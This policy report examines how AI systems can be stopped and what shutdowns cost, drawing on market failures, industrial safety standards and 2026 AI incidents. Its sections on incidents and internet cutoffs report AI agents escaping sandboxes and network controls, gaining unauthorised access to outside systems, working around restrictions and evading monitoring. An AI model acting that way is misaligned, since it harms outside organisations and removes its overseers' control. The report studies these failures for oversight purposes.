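Before the market opened, Knight's systems sent staff 97 emails that mentioned the error, but nobody had designed those emails as alerts and staff did not generally read them. The firm also had no written procedure for such an incident. Once the flood of orders began, staff tried to fix the problem by removing the new code from the seven servers where it worked, which made those servers behave like the faulty one and increased the losses.

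US rules in force since 2011 already required brokers with direct access to an exchange to run automatic checks that reject an order before it reaches the market if it would exceed a preset financial limit or appears to be a mistake. Knight had a $2 million limit on the account where the unwanted shares ended up, but it had not connected that limit to any system that could block orders. By the end, the firm held unwanted positions of about $6.65 billion. At the average pace at which those positions built up, a working limit would have blocked further orders within about a second.

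The lesson applies well to the hospital's agent, because software can add up its payments and compare the total with a daily limit. It applies less well to an agent that sends emails or searches other people's computers, because no running total measures the danger. A developer whose agent is harming strangers also has less reason to hurry than Knight, which took 45 minutes to stop even though it was losing its own money.

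### China's four-day circuit breaker

A market circuit breaker halts trading automatically when prices move too far. China introduced one at the start of 2016. A 5% rise or fall in an index of 300 large companies would stop trading for 15 minutes, and a 7% move would close the market for the day.

The breaker closed the market on its first trading day, 4 January, and again on 7 January, less than half an hour after the opening. Both times, prices reached the second limit within minutes of trading resuming. Regulators suspended the breaker on the evening of 7 January. They concluded that it had made matters worse through a "magnet effect", in which investors who expect a halt rush to sell before it begins, which triggers the halt.

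The design was probably more at fault than the idea. The two limits were so close together that a pause made a closure more likely, and China's market was then so volatile that moves of 5% were not rare. The American equivalent has limits at 7%, 13% and 20%. It halted trading on four days in March 2020, and each time the market reopened after 15 minutes and did not reach the next limit.

The useful warning for AI is about false alarms. If OpenAI's 30-minute rule paused important work every few days for false alarms, staff would soon press for a looser rule or learn to dismiss alerts quickly. The magnet effect is less relevant, because a bug in a payments agent does not get worse when people expect a shutdown. The effect could still appear among users, though. A hospital that heard its provider was close to suspending a model might push a week's invoices through in an afternoon, when it should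 be sending fewer. Market halts also have a natural end because prices can settle while people think, but a 15-minute pause does not fix a faulty model.

### Shutdown systems that engineers can rate

Chemical plants quantify how reliably their emergency shutdown systems work. Under the international standard IEC 61508, engineers rate a system that acts only rarely by the probability that it will fail when needed. A system at the lowest of four levels must fail less than one time in 10, and each level is ten times stricter than the one below, so a system at the highest must fail less than one time in 10,000. The rating covers the whole chain from the sensor to the valve, so a system with a perfect valve cannot qualify if its sensor doesn't detect the danger.

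By that measure, a fast switch contributes little on its own. Suppose a company has a 50% chance of noticing a fault in time, an 80% chance of then deciding in time to stop the system, and a 99% chance of carrying out the stop. It would succeed in about 40% of cases. Raising the chance of carrying out the stop to 99.99% would leave that at about 40%, while raising the chance of noticing the fault to 90% would bring it to about 71%.

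Engineers also know how much regular testing of a shutdown system helps, though H.R. 9917 does not require it. A hidden fault goes unnoticed, on average, for half the interval between tests. If such faults arise at an average rate λ, and staff test the system and repair any faults at intervals of T, the probability that it is broken at a random moment is therefore roughly λT/2, as long as λT is small. Suppose that changes to a provider's software break its stop command once every five years. With a test every year, the command would fail about 10% of the time, and with a monthly test, about 0.8%.

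The comparison is weakest in its failure data. Plant engineers have decades of records on how often valves stick, and most of those failures are independent of each other. Nobody has similar records for AI shutdowns. A single software mistake can disable every copy of a stop command at once, and some AI agents have looked for ways around monitoring. A figure such as 0.8% is therefore useful for choosing how often to test, but it would be misleading to treat it as a guarantee about an AI system that resists shutdown.

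Plant designers also work out how long a dangerous condition takes to become an accident and choose sensors and valves that can act within that time. AI developers can only estimate that time from past incidents. At Hugging Face, the agents went from running code on one machine to administrative control of several groups of machines in under 13 hours. OpenAI began to stop them eight days after they first ran code there. Its new targets would allow about an hour after the first sign of trouble, which would have been fast enough for that attack if the monitoring had detected it.

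## What a shutdown costs once people depend on the system

An early warning is of little use if acting on it would be too disruptive. A shutdown is usually least disruptive soon after launch, while people can still return to what they used before, as the hospital could in its payments agent's first month.

The best-known forced shutdown of an AI product came in June 2026, when the US government made Anthropic withdraw Fable 5 and Mythos 5 three days after their release. It was apparently the first time Washington had forced a commercial AI product offline, according to *US orders Anthropic to shut down Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (Stan, 2026).

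### The suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic released the two models on Tuesday 9 June. Earlier that month, President Trump had signed an executive order that set up a voluntary scheme. It let developers offer a powerful model to the government for up to 30 days before giving it to trusted partners (Sobhan, 2026, *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*). Anthropic had worked with the US government, among others, to test Fable 5's safeguards before launch.

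By Friday 12 June, officials had learned that the Amazon researchers had found a way past those safeguards. Fortune (2026) describes several calls in which Dario Amodei told senior officials that the bypass was narrow. Axios reported that the government gave Anthropic 90 minutes to take the models down before it imposed export controls, but The Decoder reported that the 90 minutes came after the order. A source familiar with Anthropic told Fortune that nobody had previously warned the company of a national security threat.

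The order was a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, which Anthropic received at 5:21 p.m. Washington time. It required Anthropic to get a licence before giving access to either model to any foreign national anywhere in the world, including its own foreign employees in the United States. Lutnick threatened civil and criminal penalties but did not explain why the restrictions were necessary, according to News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). Anthropic had switched the models off by 10 p.m., The Decoder reports. It also asked Amazon's cloud service to revoke access in every region. A copy of Amazon's notice in IsDown's *Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Access* (2026) is timestamped about four hours after the letter, if the site uses universal time.

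Anthropic cut off Americans, which Lutnick had not told it to do, because it could not check its users' nationality in real time. The penalties also encouraged caution, since serving one foreign national could be a crime, while cutting off millions of Americans broke no export rule.

Even a nationality check at Anthropic might not have been enough. Forrester's *Total Recall*, an analysis for business customers, points out that Anthropic would also have had to show that the cloud companies reselling its models and the businesses using them could keep foreign nationals out.

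AI companies had little reason to build such checks. According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), the Commerce Department had advised in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using software remotely was not an export if no technology or source code changed hands. Congress was still considering a bill to extend export controls to remote access. An order that affects only some users is much less disruptive than a full shutdown, but only if someone has already built a way to identify those users.

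### What users lost

In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), Anthropic objected to recalling a model "deployed to hundreds of millions of people". Most of them probably lost little, since Anthropic's other models stayed available. Since launch, Fable 5 had passed the requests it blocked to one of these, Opus 4.8, so many users had already been using a fallback without choosing it.

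Legion, an American company that makes software for lawyers, sued the US government on 23 June, partly because its developers include Canadians working from Canada. The Star's *Anthropic customer sues US over losing access to Fable AI model* (2026) reports that Legion called the harm of losing access immediate, irreparable and existential, and said it had instantly lost the newest tool "at the centre of its development".

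That claim is remarkable for a model that had been on sale for three days. Legion was asking the court to block the order, which normally requires showing irreparable harm, so it had a reason to describe the harm in the strongest terms. But software developers adopt new models quickly, and a small company that had rearranged its work around Fable 5 that week could have been in real trouble. The case is a reason not to assume that dependence always takes years to develop.

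In an open letter to Lutnick and the National Cyber Director, security professionals argued that the order had taken the best models away from people who defend computer systems. Axios' *Cyber leaders defend Anthropic's banned model* (2026) counted over 40 signatures that Sunday evening, and SC Media later counted 126, including at least 26 from current and former heads of security. InfoQ (2026) reports that Mythos had already found 23,019 software issues, 6,202 of them of high or critical severity.

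But SC Media also reports that Zack Korman, who cofounded an AI security company, criticized the letter. Korman noted that most defenders would have had no access to Mythos's abilities anyway, and thought the letter contradicted itself. The signatories did say both that defenders had lost their best models and that other available models could do what had alarmed the government. If other models were nearly as good, neither defenders nor attackers would have lost much during the suspension, so the order would have prevented little harm.

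### How the models came back

The White House intended the ban to be temporary. Its AI adviser, David Sacks, wrote that officials hoped Anthropic would fix the problem and that the model would return to general release as soon as possible, according to InfoQ. Anthropic reviewed the evidence with the government and Amazon, and worked with the government on the classifier that now blocks the reported technique.

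On 26 June, Lutnick exempted some trusted partners from the licence requirement for Mythos 5. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, puts their number at over 100 US companies and federal agencies. Fable 5 customers waited until 1 July, when Anthropic restored the model worldwide, nearly 19 days after switching it off. The government had lifted all the controls the day before.

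In return, Anthropic had promised to look for and fix security risks, work with the government on procedures for current and future models, and report malicious activity. Lutnick warned that the department could reimpose the controls if Anthropic broke these promises or if circumstances changed. Anyone who has built on Fable 5 since July has therefore done so knowing that the government might withdraw it again.

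### A weak test of dependence

The suspension showed that officials can quickly stop a model that runs on a provider's servers, and the order also took effect through at least one reseller. It was a poor test of whether society can bear the consequences of a shutdown.

One is the models' age. Forrester thought the suspension had probably done businesses little damage, because most had not yet built Fable 5 into their products and services. That judgement is early, since Forrester published it before the models returned, but it is plausible. Few organisations let a three-day-old model run anything essential, and none could have dismissed its staff and lost the ability to do the work by hand in that time.

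Anthropic's older models also kept working, so customers only had to go back to the previous version, which is much easier than doing without AI. It would be a harder test if customers lost every Anthropic model at once after building on them for a year.

Even switching back to an older model can go wrong. Forrester warns that models behave differently, so moving work between them may require changes to the surrounding software. The hospital's harness might expect each payment instruction in a format that the older model sometimes gets wrong. Forrester recommends that companies test their fallback models before they need them, list every process that names one specific model, and ask whether their suppliers have done the same. The hospital might not know, for example, that the company that schedules its operating theatres also uses Fable 5.

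Forrester advises against simply moving to a provider outside the United States, because that provider would answer to another government. It suggests using foreign models as a backup and running some models locally.

### Systems that people already relied on

The Pentagon's attempt to remove Claude in 2026 is a better example of an entrenched system. According to Bove, the Department of Defense designated Anthropic a "supply-chain risk" after the company refused to let the department use its models for surveillance or autonomous warfare. The military had been using Claude on classified networks through the software company Palantir, among others.

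On 27 February, Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products immediately, but gave the Pentagon and some other agencies up to six months to phase them out. By comparison, Anthropic reportedly got 90 minutes in June.

The war with Iran began the next day. Newsweek reported in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (November 2026) that Maven, Palantir's AI-enabled targeting system, helped the military strike more than 1,000 targets within 24 hours. Maven was reportedly running Claude at the time, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic's CEO says he doesn't know if Claude was used* (June 2026). So the military seems to have kept using Claude in the war just after the president ordered its removal.

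Officials may have wanted Claude gone at once but been unable to replace it safely in a day, especially at the start of a war. Or they may never have thought the model itself was dangerous, since the dispute was about the terms on which Anthropic would supply it. Someone who feared that Claude would sabotage a targeting system would be unlikely to leave it there for six months. Both explanations are probably partly true. In late March a federal judge temporarily blocked much of the ban, so any use after that is weak evidence of dependence.

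The withdrawal of GPT-4o shows another kind of dependence. On 7 August 2025, OpenAI released GPT-5 and removed GPT-4o, which was about 15 months old, from ChatGPT's model menu. Users complained within hours. Some had built their work around the older model, and others had grown attached to its manner and felt they had lost a companion. The next day, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said paying subscribers would get it back, and they did within a week.

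Many of these users rejected a replacement that scored better on most tests and cost them nothing extra. Whether a replacement is good enough depends on what people used the old system for, which its designers may not know. This matters for safety because the features that attach people to a model may also be harmful. In April 2025, OpenAI reversed an update that made GPT-4o flatter its users excessively.

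OpenAI first withdrew GPT-4o to simplify its product, though, and might have resisted the complaints if the model had been clearly dangerous. It finally removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026, despite renewed complaints. It gave about two weeks' notice and said that only 0.1% of users still chose the model each day.

| | Fable 5, June 2026 | Claude at the Pentagon, 2026 | GPT-4o in ChatGPT, August 2025 |
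|---|---|---|---|
| Time in use | Three days | More than a year | About 15 months |
| Notice to users | None | Up to six months | None |
| Main alternative | Opus 4.8 | Other companies' models | GPT-5 |
| What happened | All users lost access for nearly 19 days | Use reportedly continued in a war | Paying users got it back within a week |

The system people had used for three days stayed off until the government relented, while the two they had used for more than a year stayed on or soon came back. This pattern fits the idea that dependence makes a system harder to stop, but three cases cannot establish a rule, and these differ in many other ways. For example, Fable 5 was the only case in which a government threatened a provider with penalties if it did not act at once.

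### What sudden failures cost

No government has yet switched off an AI system that a whole industry relies on. Failures of other shared systems give some idea of how much damage a shutdown might do.

*Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes* (Associated Press, November 2026) reported outages between 11 and 17 November at Microsoft 365, JPMorgan Chase, Apple and the National Security Agency. A network fault at the Federal Aviation Administration also caused the longest nationwide grounding of flights in 25 years. The government and the companies said they had no evidence of a cyberattack or of any link between the outages, and Microsoft said AI had not caused its own. The director of national intelligence attributed the National Security Agency's outage to the rush to patch flaws that AI had found. That explanation links the outage to AI, but not to the failure of an AI system.

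These outages are therefore evidence only about the harm caused by losing a shared system. They harmed many people who had never chosen the supplier and could not have arranged a fallback, such as passengers on grounded flights, who have no say in which network the aviation authority uses.

The grounding also shows the value of a safe state, a condition in which a system can stay without immediate danger. Planes that have not taken off are safe at the airport, so a stop causes delays and financial losses but few deaths. An AI system that adjusts the doses of patients in intensive care would have no such state, because the patients need treatment whether or not the system is on. Before relying on such a system, a hospital would need staff who could take over within minutes.

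An earlier outage gives a better idea of how much a shutdown could cost. On 19 July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike distributed a faulty update that crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers. Parametrix, which insures against such outages, estimated that the outage directly cost the 500 largest US companies, excluding Microsoft, $5.4 billion. CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but technicians had to repair many of the computers by hand, and some airlines took days to recover.

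Restarting a model on a provider's servers should be easier, because nobody has to visit each customer's computers. But the work that piled up during the shutdown would still be there. A hospital that got its agent back after a month would have a month of invoices to pay and would be wise to check them more carefully than usual.

### How much businesses depend on AI

About a quarter of US businesses use AI, according to Census Bureau figures that Fortune reported in *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (December 2026). In computing and publishing, the share is above 60%. Gallup's *How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work* (November 2026) found that 53% of US employees use AI at work at least a few times a year, but only 16% use it daily. McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026* (August 2026) found that 37% of companies reported any effect of AI on their operating profit, no more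 than before.

On these figures, most businesses could probably lose AI for a day without serious trouble. Dependence is concentrated in some industries and among a minority of workers, so the harm from a shutdown would depend heavily on which system was shut down. Businesses in most of the economy still have time to build fallbacks while people remember how to do the work themselves.

The figures could understate dependence, because a business that doesn't use AI itself may rely on a supplier that does, as Forrester warns. A system can also be essential without raising profits. Email adds little to most companies' measured profit today, because their competitors have it too, but few could work for a week without it.

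None of these figures measures how many businesses could carry on without AI, which matters more for steerability than how many use it. McEachran and Forrester both urge companies to prepare for a shutdown. A survey could check how prepared they are by asking when a business last did an essential task with its AI system switched off, how long the task took and how many errors staff made. Asking only whether the business has a plan would be less useful, because a business can write one quickly and never test it.

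### When a stop is worth its cost

The hospital's rule for pausing its agent also applies to an industry-wide shutdown. Stopping is justified if p, the probability of the feared harm, is greater than c/h, the cost of stopping divided by the harm avoided.

Suppose officials fear that a new system could cause $10 billion of harm, and stopping it would cost only $50 million. They should stop it if the probability of the harm is above 0.5%. Fable 5 could be a similar case. If 200 million people each lost 25 cents' worth of convenience by using an older model for a few weeks, the total would be $50 million.

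Now suppose the same system has become essential, and stopping it would cost $4 billion. The threshold rises to 40%. The danger is as large as before, but officials now need a probability 80 times as high to justify a stop. If a fallback cut the cost of stopping to $400 million, the threshold would fall to 4%.

The same figures give the value of a fallback. Officials who follow the rule choose whichever has the lower expected cost, carrying on (ph, the expected harm) or stopping (c). Their expected cost is therefore the smaller of the two, and a fallback that lowers the cost of stopping from c to c′ reduces it by min(ph, c) − min(ph, c′).

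| Probability of the harm | Best choice without a fallback | Best choice with a fallback | What the fallback saves |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | Carry on, expected cost $200 million | Carry on, expected cost $200 million | Nothing |
| 10% | Carry on, expected cost $1 billion | Stop, cost $400 million | $600 million |
| 50% | Stop, cost $4 billion | Stop, cost $400 million | $3.6 billion |

If a system has a 10% chance of causing a disaster, officials would be right to shut it down only if they had a fallback. If an alarm signaling that level of risk came once every ten years on average, the fallback would be worth about $60 million a year, and more if it also helped during ordinary outages. That value is roughly the most it would be worth spending each year to maintain the fallback.

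A short pause can also be worthwhile when the probability of danger, p, is too low to justify a full shutdown. Suppose the $4 billion is the cost of a 20-day shutdown, at $200 million a day, and one day of investigation would settle whether the danger is real. Officials could pause the system for a day and continue the shutdown only if it is. The expected cost, in billions of dollars, is 0.2 + 3.8p, compared with 10p for carrying on. The pause is better than carrying on if p is above 0.2/6.2, or about 3%, while the threshold for a full shutdown is 40%.

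Few investigations would be so quick or conclusive. Still, Anthropic argued on the evening of the June order that other public models could find the same vulnerabilities, and independent experts could probably have tested that claim within days. A short first order with a review at the end might have avoided most of the 19 days.

The harm from a real shutdown also doesn't grow at a steady rate. Suppose the hospital receives $200,000 of bills a day, its agent normally pays them on arrival, and suppliers allow 30 days for payment. A 19-day suspension would leave $3.8 million unpaid but nothing overdue. After 60 days, $6 million would be overdue and some suppliers might have stopped delivering. For a system with no safe state, the first hour could do the most harm.

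### What the rule leaves out

In an emergency, nobody knows p. Officials might be able to say only that it lies between 1% and 20%. In the example, that range is enough to justify a $50 million stop and to rule out a $4 billion one. It doesn't settle the case with the fallback, because the 4% threshold falls within that range, but a mistake would then cost much less.

The rule also holds only if a stop prevents the whole harm. If it prevents only a share q, the threshold becomes c/(qh). Anthropic argued that attackers could get the same results from weaker models, which would make q very small. If withdrawing Fable 5 had prevented only 5% of a $10 billion harm, the threshold for a $50 million stop would have been 10% instead of 0.5%. The suspension could even have increased the harm if some customers had moved to models with weaker safeguards.

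The total loss from a shutdown doesn't show who bears it. Legion bore losses that the officials who signed the order did not, and the people a shutdown protects may never learn that they were in danger. Officials might therefore stop a system too readily if its users are foreigners who can't vote, which is part of what worried Europeans in June. Compensation for wrongful orders would make officials consider these losses, but it would also make them hesitate when they should act.

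Some losses are hard to express in dollars. A shutdown of hospital software might kill some patients and save others, and many people would not accept a decision based only on comparing the two numbers. Somebody who thinks that an AI system could end human civilisation will set h so high that almost any probability justifies a stop. The decision then depends almost entirely on whether that fear is credible, which the formula doesn't help to judge.

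Perhaps the rule's most serious omission is that it takes the cost of stopping as given. If switching off a provider's system would cost $4 billion, the provider could run a 39% risk of a $10 billion disaster and the system would still stay on under the rule. The more a provider's customers depend on it, the safer it is from a shutdown order, so it has little reason to help them build a fallback. Customers also have too little reason to build one themselves, because most of the benefit would go to strangers protected by an earlier stop. The hospital saves money by letting its clerks go, but nobody budgets for the resulting rise in the threshold for stopping its provider's model.

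## What is known about whether structural rules work

A law could require the hospital to keep the fallback that it has no financial reason to keep, but the hospital might not obey. Or it might obey by having clerks pay the bills by hand for one day each quarter, then find that this practice helps little when its agent is off for a month. The law would reduce harm only if the hospital lost less in a real shutdown than it would have without the law.

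Companies and governments have adopted many structural rules for AI, and there is some evidence that they follow them. There is much less evidence on whether the rules reduce harm, partly because most of them are less than two years old and the disasters they aim to prevent are rare.

### Cutting off the internet

An agent with no connection to the outside world can't use one to harm people there, which is the reason for access limits. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) describes what happened without such a limit when Britain's AI Security Institute asked Mythos 5 to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. The institute had deliberately left internet access on, as it usually did then, and the model ran without its usual cybersecurity safeguards. In nine of 43 runs, the model went beyond the intended scope of the test in ways that affected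 real people and organisations.

That is 21% of runs, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 11% to 35%. The institute no longer turns on internet access by default, but it would take many runs to show that this change worked. If 43 runs without access produced no such incident, the true rate could still be as high as 7%. The institute would need about 300 runs without an incident to be 95% confident that the rate was below 1%.

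People can also believe a limit is in place when it isn't. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. The evaluators had told Claude that it was in a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected it to the open internet. When Anthropic checked recent evaluations in its own sandboxes (environments meant to isolate a model), it found no model that had broken through the boundary to outside resources. It did find several configuration mistakes that models had used, though none led to harm outside the sandbox. Configuration mistakes therefore seem to have been a bigger problem at Anthropic than weak sandbox boundaries.

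OpenAI's experience is more worrying, because its limit on agents' internet access failed soon after the company strengthened it. On 18 August, OpenAI announced network controls designed to prevent any single compromised program or service from giving an agent unauthorised internet access. Thirty-three days later, an agent in training got out through a gap in those controls and sent questions to a public chatbot. Kahn (2026) noted in *OpenAI pauses training a second time* that this was the first such escape OpenAI had reported since August, and thought it suggested that the August measures were insufficient.

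The monitoring worked better than the barrier. According to 日本時事新聞, the monitoring detected the behaviour within 15 minutes, and a person began to check three minutes later. But staff took about two and a half hours to stop the job, although OpenAI's August rule for top-priority alerts allows only 30 minutes to rule out a false alarm. Either this alert had a lower priority or staff did not follow the rule. OpenAI then added blocks in two independent layers.

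In October, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) disclosed that Claude had sometimes worked around restrictions on data and on its own web tool. The company cut off live web access for its internal evaluations, according to Southern's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (2026). Europa Press' *Anthropic desconecta de internet sus evaluaciones de IA* (2026) reported that the suspension is supposed to last until Anthropic can guarantee control of its agents.

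Two weeks later, OpenAI announced that its frontier models would no longer have internet access during training (Campbell, 2026, *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training*). According to OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment*, the company built an offline environment and had its strongest models attack it. The models found ways to escape hardened virtual machines, reach the internet by new routes and communicate between tasks that should have been isolated. OpenAI then strengthened its defences and resumed frontier training.

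This is good evidence that OpenAI's testing can find serious holes, and a reason to doubt that it has found them all. A better measure would be the number of escapes per million training tasks before and after the change, counted by an outside body.

The limit on internet access also ends when a model becomes useful. Before a public release, OpenAI lets its staff use the model in their daily work, where it can reach the internet, the company's Slack messages, its source code and its internal infrastructure. 日本時事新聞 reports that OpenAI calls this a major change in risk and relies more on alignment, classifiers and monitoring from then on. Cutting off internet access therefore protects people mainly while developers know least about a model, and it does not replace narrow permissions later.

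### Restricted release

A developer worried about a finished model can release it to a few trusted users first. Anthropic did this in April 2026 with Claude Mythos Preview, a model unusually good at finding security flaws. Through a programme called Project Glasswing, the company gave the model only to about a dozen large partners and more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain important software. It wanted defenders to find and repair flaws before attackers had a comparable tool.

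The defenders did find flaws, including the 6,202 of high or critical severity that Mythos had identified by June. But defenders still have to repair the flaws they find, and many flaws would never have led to an attack.

To illustrate with invented shares, suppose 80% of the 6,202 serious issues are real flaws, maintainers repair half of those before attackers get a similar model, and attackers would have exploited one in ten of the repaired flaws. The programme would then have prevented attackers from exploiting about 250 flaws. If maintainers repaired only a tenth of the real flaws in time, the number would be about 50. The benefit therefore depends as much on how quickly maintainers repair software as on how well the model finds flaws.

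Restricting a model's release also seems to delay public access to similar capabilities by months rather than years. Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public about nine weeks after it announced Mythos Preview, though with classifiers meant to block dangerous requests. By early November, anyone could download Kimi K3.1 Pro, which also did well on a test of writing exploits, although that result does not establish that it matches Mythos.

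The restriction may not have been complete. Bloomberg reported in April that a small group of unauthorised users had gained access to Mythos Preview through an outside contractor's systems, and Anthropic said it was investigating. Adding partners makes the programme more useful to defenders but also gives intruders more ways to get in.

Anthropic kept the less restricted Mythos 5 in a trusted-access programme even though its own tests had found low levels of misaligned behaviour. DeBardeleben infers from this and the government's later order that neither the company nor officials thought a well-behaved model was safe enough for everyone to use. That is a fair reading of what they believed, but it is not evidence that the restriction prevented any attacks.

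An earlier case is also inconclusive. In 2019, OpenAI released its language model GPT-2 in four stages over nine months because it feared that people would use the model to produce disinformation. The company reported no strong evidence of misuse. But two graduate students published a replica in August, before OpenAI released the full model in November, and that did not lead to a wave of disinformation either. The model may have been less dangerous than OpenAI feared.

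### Safety cases and internal reviews

A safety case is an argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. It divides that claim into smaller ones and gives evidence for each. The hospital might claim that its agent can't lose more than $20,000 before somebody notices. That would depend on smaller claims that the agent can pay only known suppliers, that staff compare payments with invoices every day, and that the comparison catches duplicates. An assessor who found that nobody checks the ledger at weekends would know which claim had failed.

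OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (28 September 2026) argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Its early guidelines cover technical safeguards, day-to-day operations and incident investigation. OpenAI would like this documentation to reach the standard of a full safety case, but calls that an "aspirational north star". It doubts that developers can yet match the rigour of aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of AI capability brings behaviour that is hard to predict.

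The September escape shows both the weakness and the value of a safety case. One written in August could have relied on the claim that no single failure would let an agent reach the internet. That claim would have looked well supported but been disproved within five weeks. But with the claim in writing, OpenAI would have known what the escape had disproved and which other decisions rested on the same assumption.

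By November, OpenAI required a safety review of a model and its safeguards before the model moved from isolated research to use by staff, and again before public release. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, from April 2025, a group of senior staff called the Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards. OpenAI's leadership, which would lose most from a delay, can accept or reject the recommendation, and a committee of the board oversees the decision.

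There is some evidence that these procedures change what OpenAI does. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* reports that the company concluded on 1 September that Astra was its first model with a Critical level of cybersecurity capability, which required stronger safeguards. OpenAI had already paused many Astra jobs while the evidence was preliminary, and it later released the model with additional protections. The assessment delayed Astra and changed the conditions of its release, although the Hugging Face breach was also a strong reason for caution. The procedures would face a harder test if reviewers wanted to hold back a model that leadership badly wanted to sell.

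Older industries have used safety cases for decades, with mixed results. Britain required them for offshore oil and gas installations after the Piper Alpha disaster killed 167 people in 1988. Serious leaks later became less common, but operators also changed their equipment and management, and a new regulator took over inspections, so it is hard to credit the safety cases alone.

The loss of a Royal Air Force Nimrod shows how safety cases can fail. The aircraft had one when it caught fire over Afghanistan in September 2006, killing all 14 people on board. A government-commissioned review by the lawyer Charles Haddon-Cave found in 2009 that the safety case had left about 40% of the hazards "open" and another 30% "unclassified". Everyone involved had assumed the aircraft was safe because it had flown for 30 years, and they treated the document as a formality.

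Saparning tries to prevent this kind of paperwork in the proposed licensing scheme for AI. An assessor could not score a deployment until all the required evidence was present, and a cryptographic fingerprint would show whether anyone had altered a document afterwards. These checks would have exposed missing pages, but a fingerprint can't detect a bad argument, so an expert with a reason to be sceptical still has to read the documents.

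### People who approve AI decisions

Many rules rely on a person to approve or correct what an AI system proposes. Ben Green, a scholar of technology policy, examined 41 such policies in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022). Some prohibit decisions made entirely by software, some require that officials be free to overrule it, and others require "meaningful" human involvement. Green concluded that people are mostly unable to do the job these policies give them. Worse, requiring oversight can make a government comfortable with a faulty algorithm and leave a junior official to take the blame.

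Green did not measure how many errors the 41 policies let through. The case against these policies rests on experiments about how people use algorithmic advice. Several newer experiments have tested professionals. Dratsch and colleagues (2023) showed radiologists mammograms with a rating that supposedly came from AI. Jabbour and colleagues (2023) gave clinicians advice from a deliberately biased model about patients with respiratory failure. Qazi and colleagues (2025) had physicians diagnose written cases with help from a language model, and planted errors in half of the advice that one group received. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc (2023) tested whether people in the Netherlands, including civil servants, defer more to an algorithm than to a human expert.

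| Experiment | Participants | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Dratsch and colleagues | 27 radiologists | When the AI was wrong instead of right, correct ratings fell from 80% to 20% among the least experienced and from 82% to 46% among the most experienced |
| Jabbour and colleagues | 457 clinicians | Accuracy was 73% without AI and about 11 points lower with the biased model |
| Qazi and colleagues | 44 physicians | The average score was 85% with error-free advice and 73% with the planted errors |
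| Alon-Barkat and Busuioc | 605, 904 and 1,345 people in three experiments | People did not defer more to an algorithm than to a human expert |

The medical results are strong evidence that bad advice misleads professionals. Training doesn't fully solve the problem, since Qazi's physicians were misled even though they had all taken a 20-hour course on using AI. This casts doubt on rules such as Article 14 of the EU's AI Act, which expects overseers to stay aware of their tendency to trust a machine too much. The Dutch results suggest that this tendency isn't limited to AI. People may follow bad advice from an algorithm for the same reasons they follow it from a consultant, so replacing the algorithm with a human adviser might not help.

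A human reviewer can still be useful. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) combined the results of 106 experiments and found that people working with AI did better on average than people working alone, but slightly worse than the better of the two alone. Combining them tended to help when the person was more accurate than the AI, and to hurt when the AI was more accurate. A reviewer is therefore most valuable when they have relevant knowledge that is missing from the system.

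The experiments probably understate how hard it is to catch rare errors, because most people stop looking carefully when nearly everything they check is correct. Qazi's physicians saw errors in half of their cases, while a finance officer might see one bad payment in several hundred. If the hospital lowered its approval limit from $10,000 to $500, the officer would see far more payments but might examine each one less closely. An officer who sees only the invoice also could not tell that the hospital had paid it the week before.

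Airports have a partial remedy for inattention. Their software sometimes inserts an image of a weapon into the X-ray of a real bag, so managers can measure how many threats screeners catch. The hospital could also plant a fake duplicate invoice every week. If the officer caught 45 out of 50, the officer's true detection rate would probably be between 79% and 96%, which is much more informative than a policy requiring an officer to approve each payment.

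OpenAI takes another approach with staff who use its coding agent. By default, an automatic reviewer looks for potentially dangerous operations and sends them back to the user, according to 日本時事新聞. Users can then focus on the cases that seem to need their attention, but they never see a danger that the reviewer misses. Planted errors could test this arrangement too.

Green would require government agencies to show that the proposed human oversight works before they adopt an algorithm. A rule like this would be easy to apply to the hospital, since a few weeks of planted invoices would supply the evidence. It would be harder to apply to rare and severe failures, because nobody can run enough realistic trials.

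### Rules for essential suppliers

Financial regulators have gone further than most in addressing dependence on technology companies. The European Union's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) has applied to banks, insurers and other financial firms since January 2025. Firms must keep a register of their technology contracts, report major incidents and test their systems. If a supplier supports a critical or important function, the firm also needs an exit strategy that lets it leave the supplier without disrupting its business.

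DORA defines technology services broadly enough to cover access to an AI model that a bank buys. It would apply to the hospital's bank but not to the hospital, which is not a financial firm.

The EU's three financial supervisors also directly oversee suppliers that they designate as critical. Their first list, from November 2025, contained 19 companies, including Amazon's cloud business, Google Cloud and Microsoft, but not OpenAI or Anthropic. Supervisors could therefore examine a cloud company that resells a model, but had no direct oversight of the developer that can change or withdraw it.

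Supervisors can demand information from a designated company and inspect it. If the company refuses, they can fine it up to 1% of its average daily worldwide turnover for each day of delay, for up to six months. A company with €100 billion in annual turnover would pay up to about €2.7 million a day. Supervisors can't fine a company for rejecting their security recommendations, but they can publicise the refusal. As a last resort, national authorities can order financial firms to suspend or end their use of the service. This power resembles Britain's proposed vendor directions and would be just as hard to use against a service that banks depend on.

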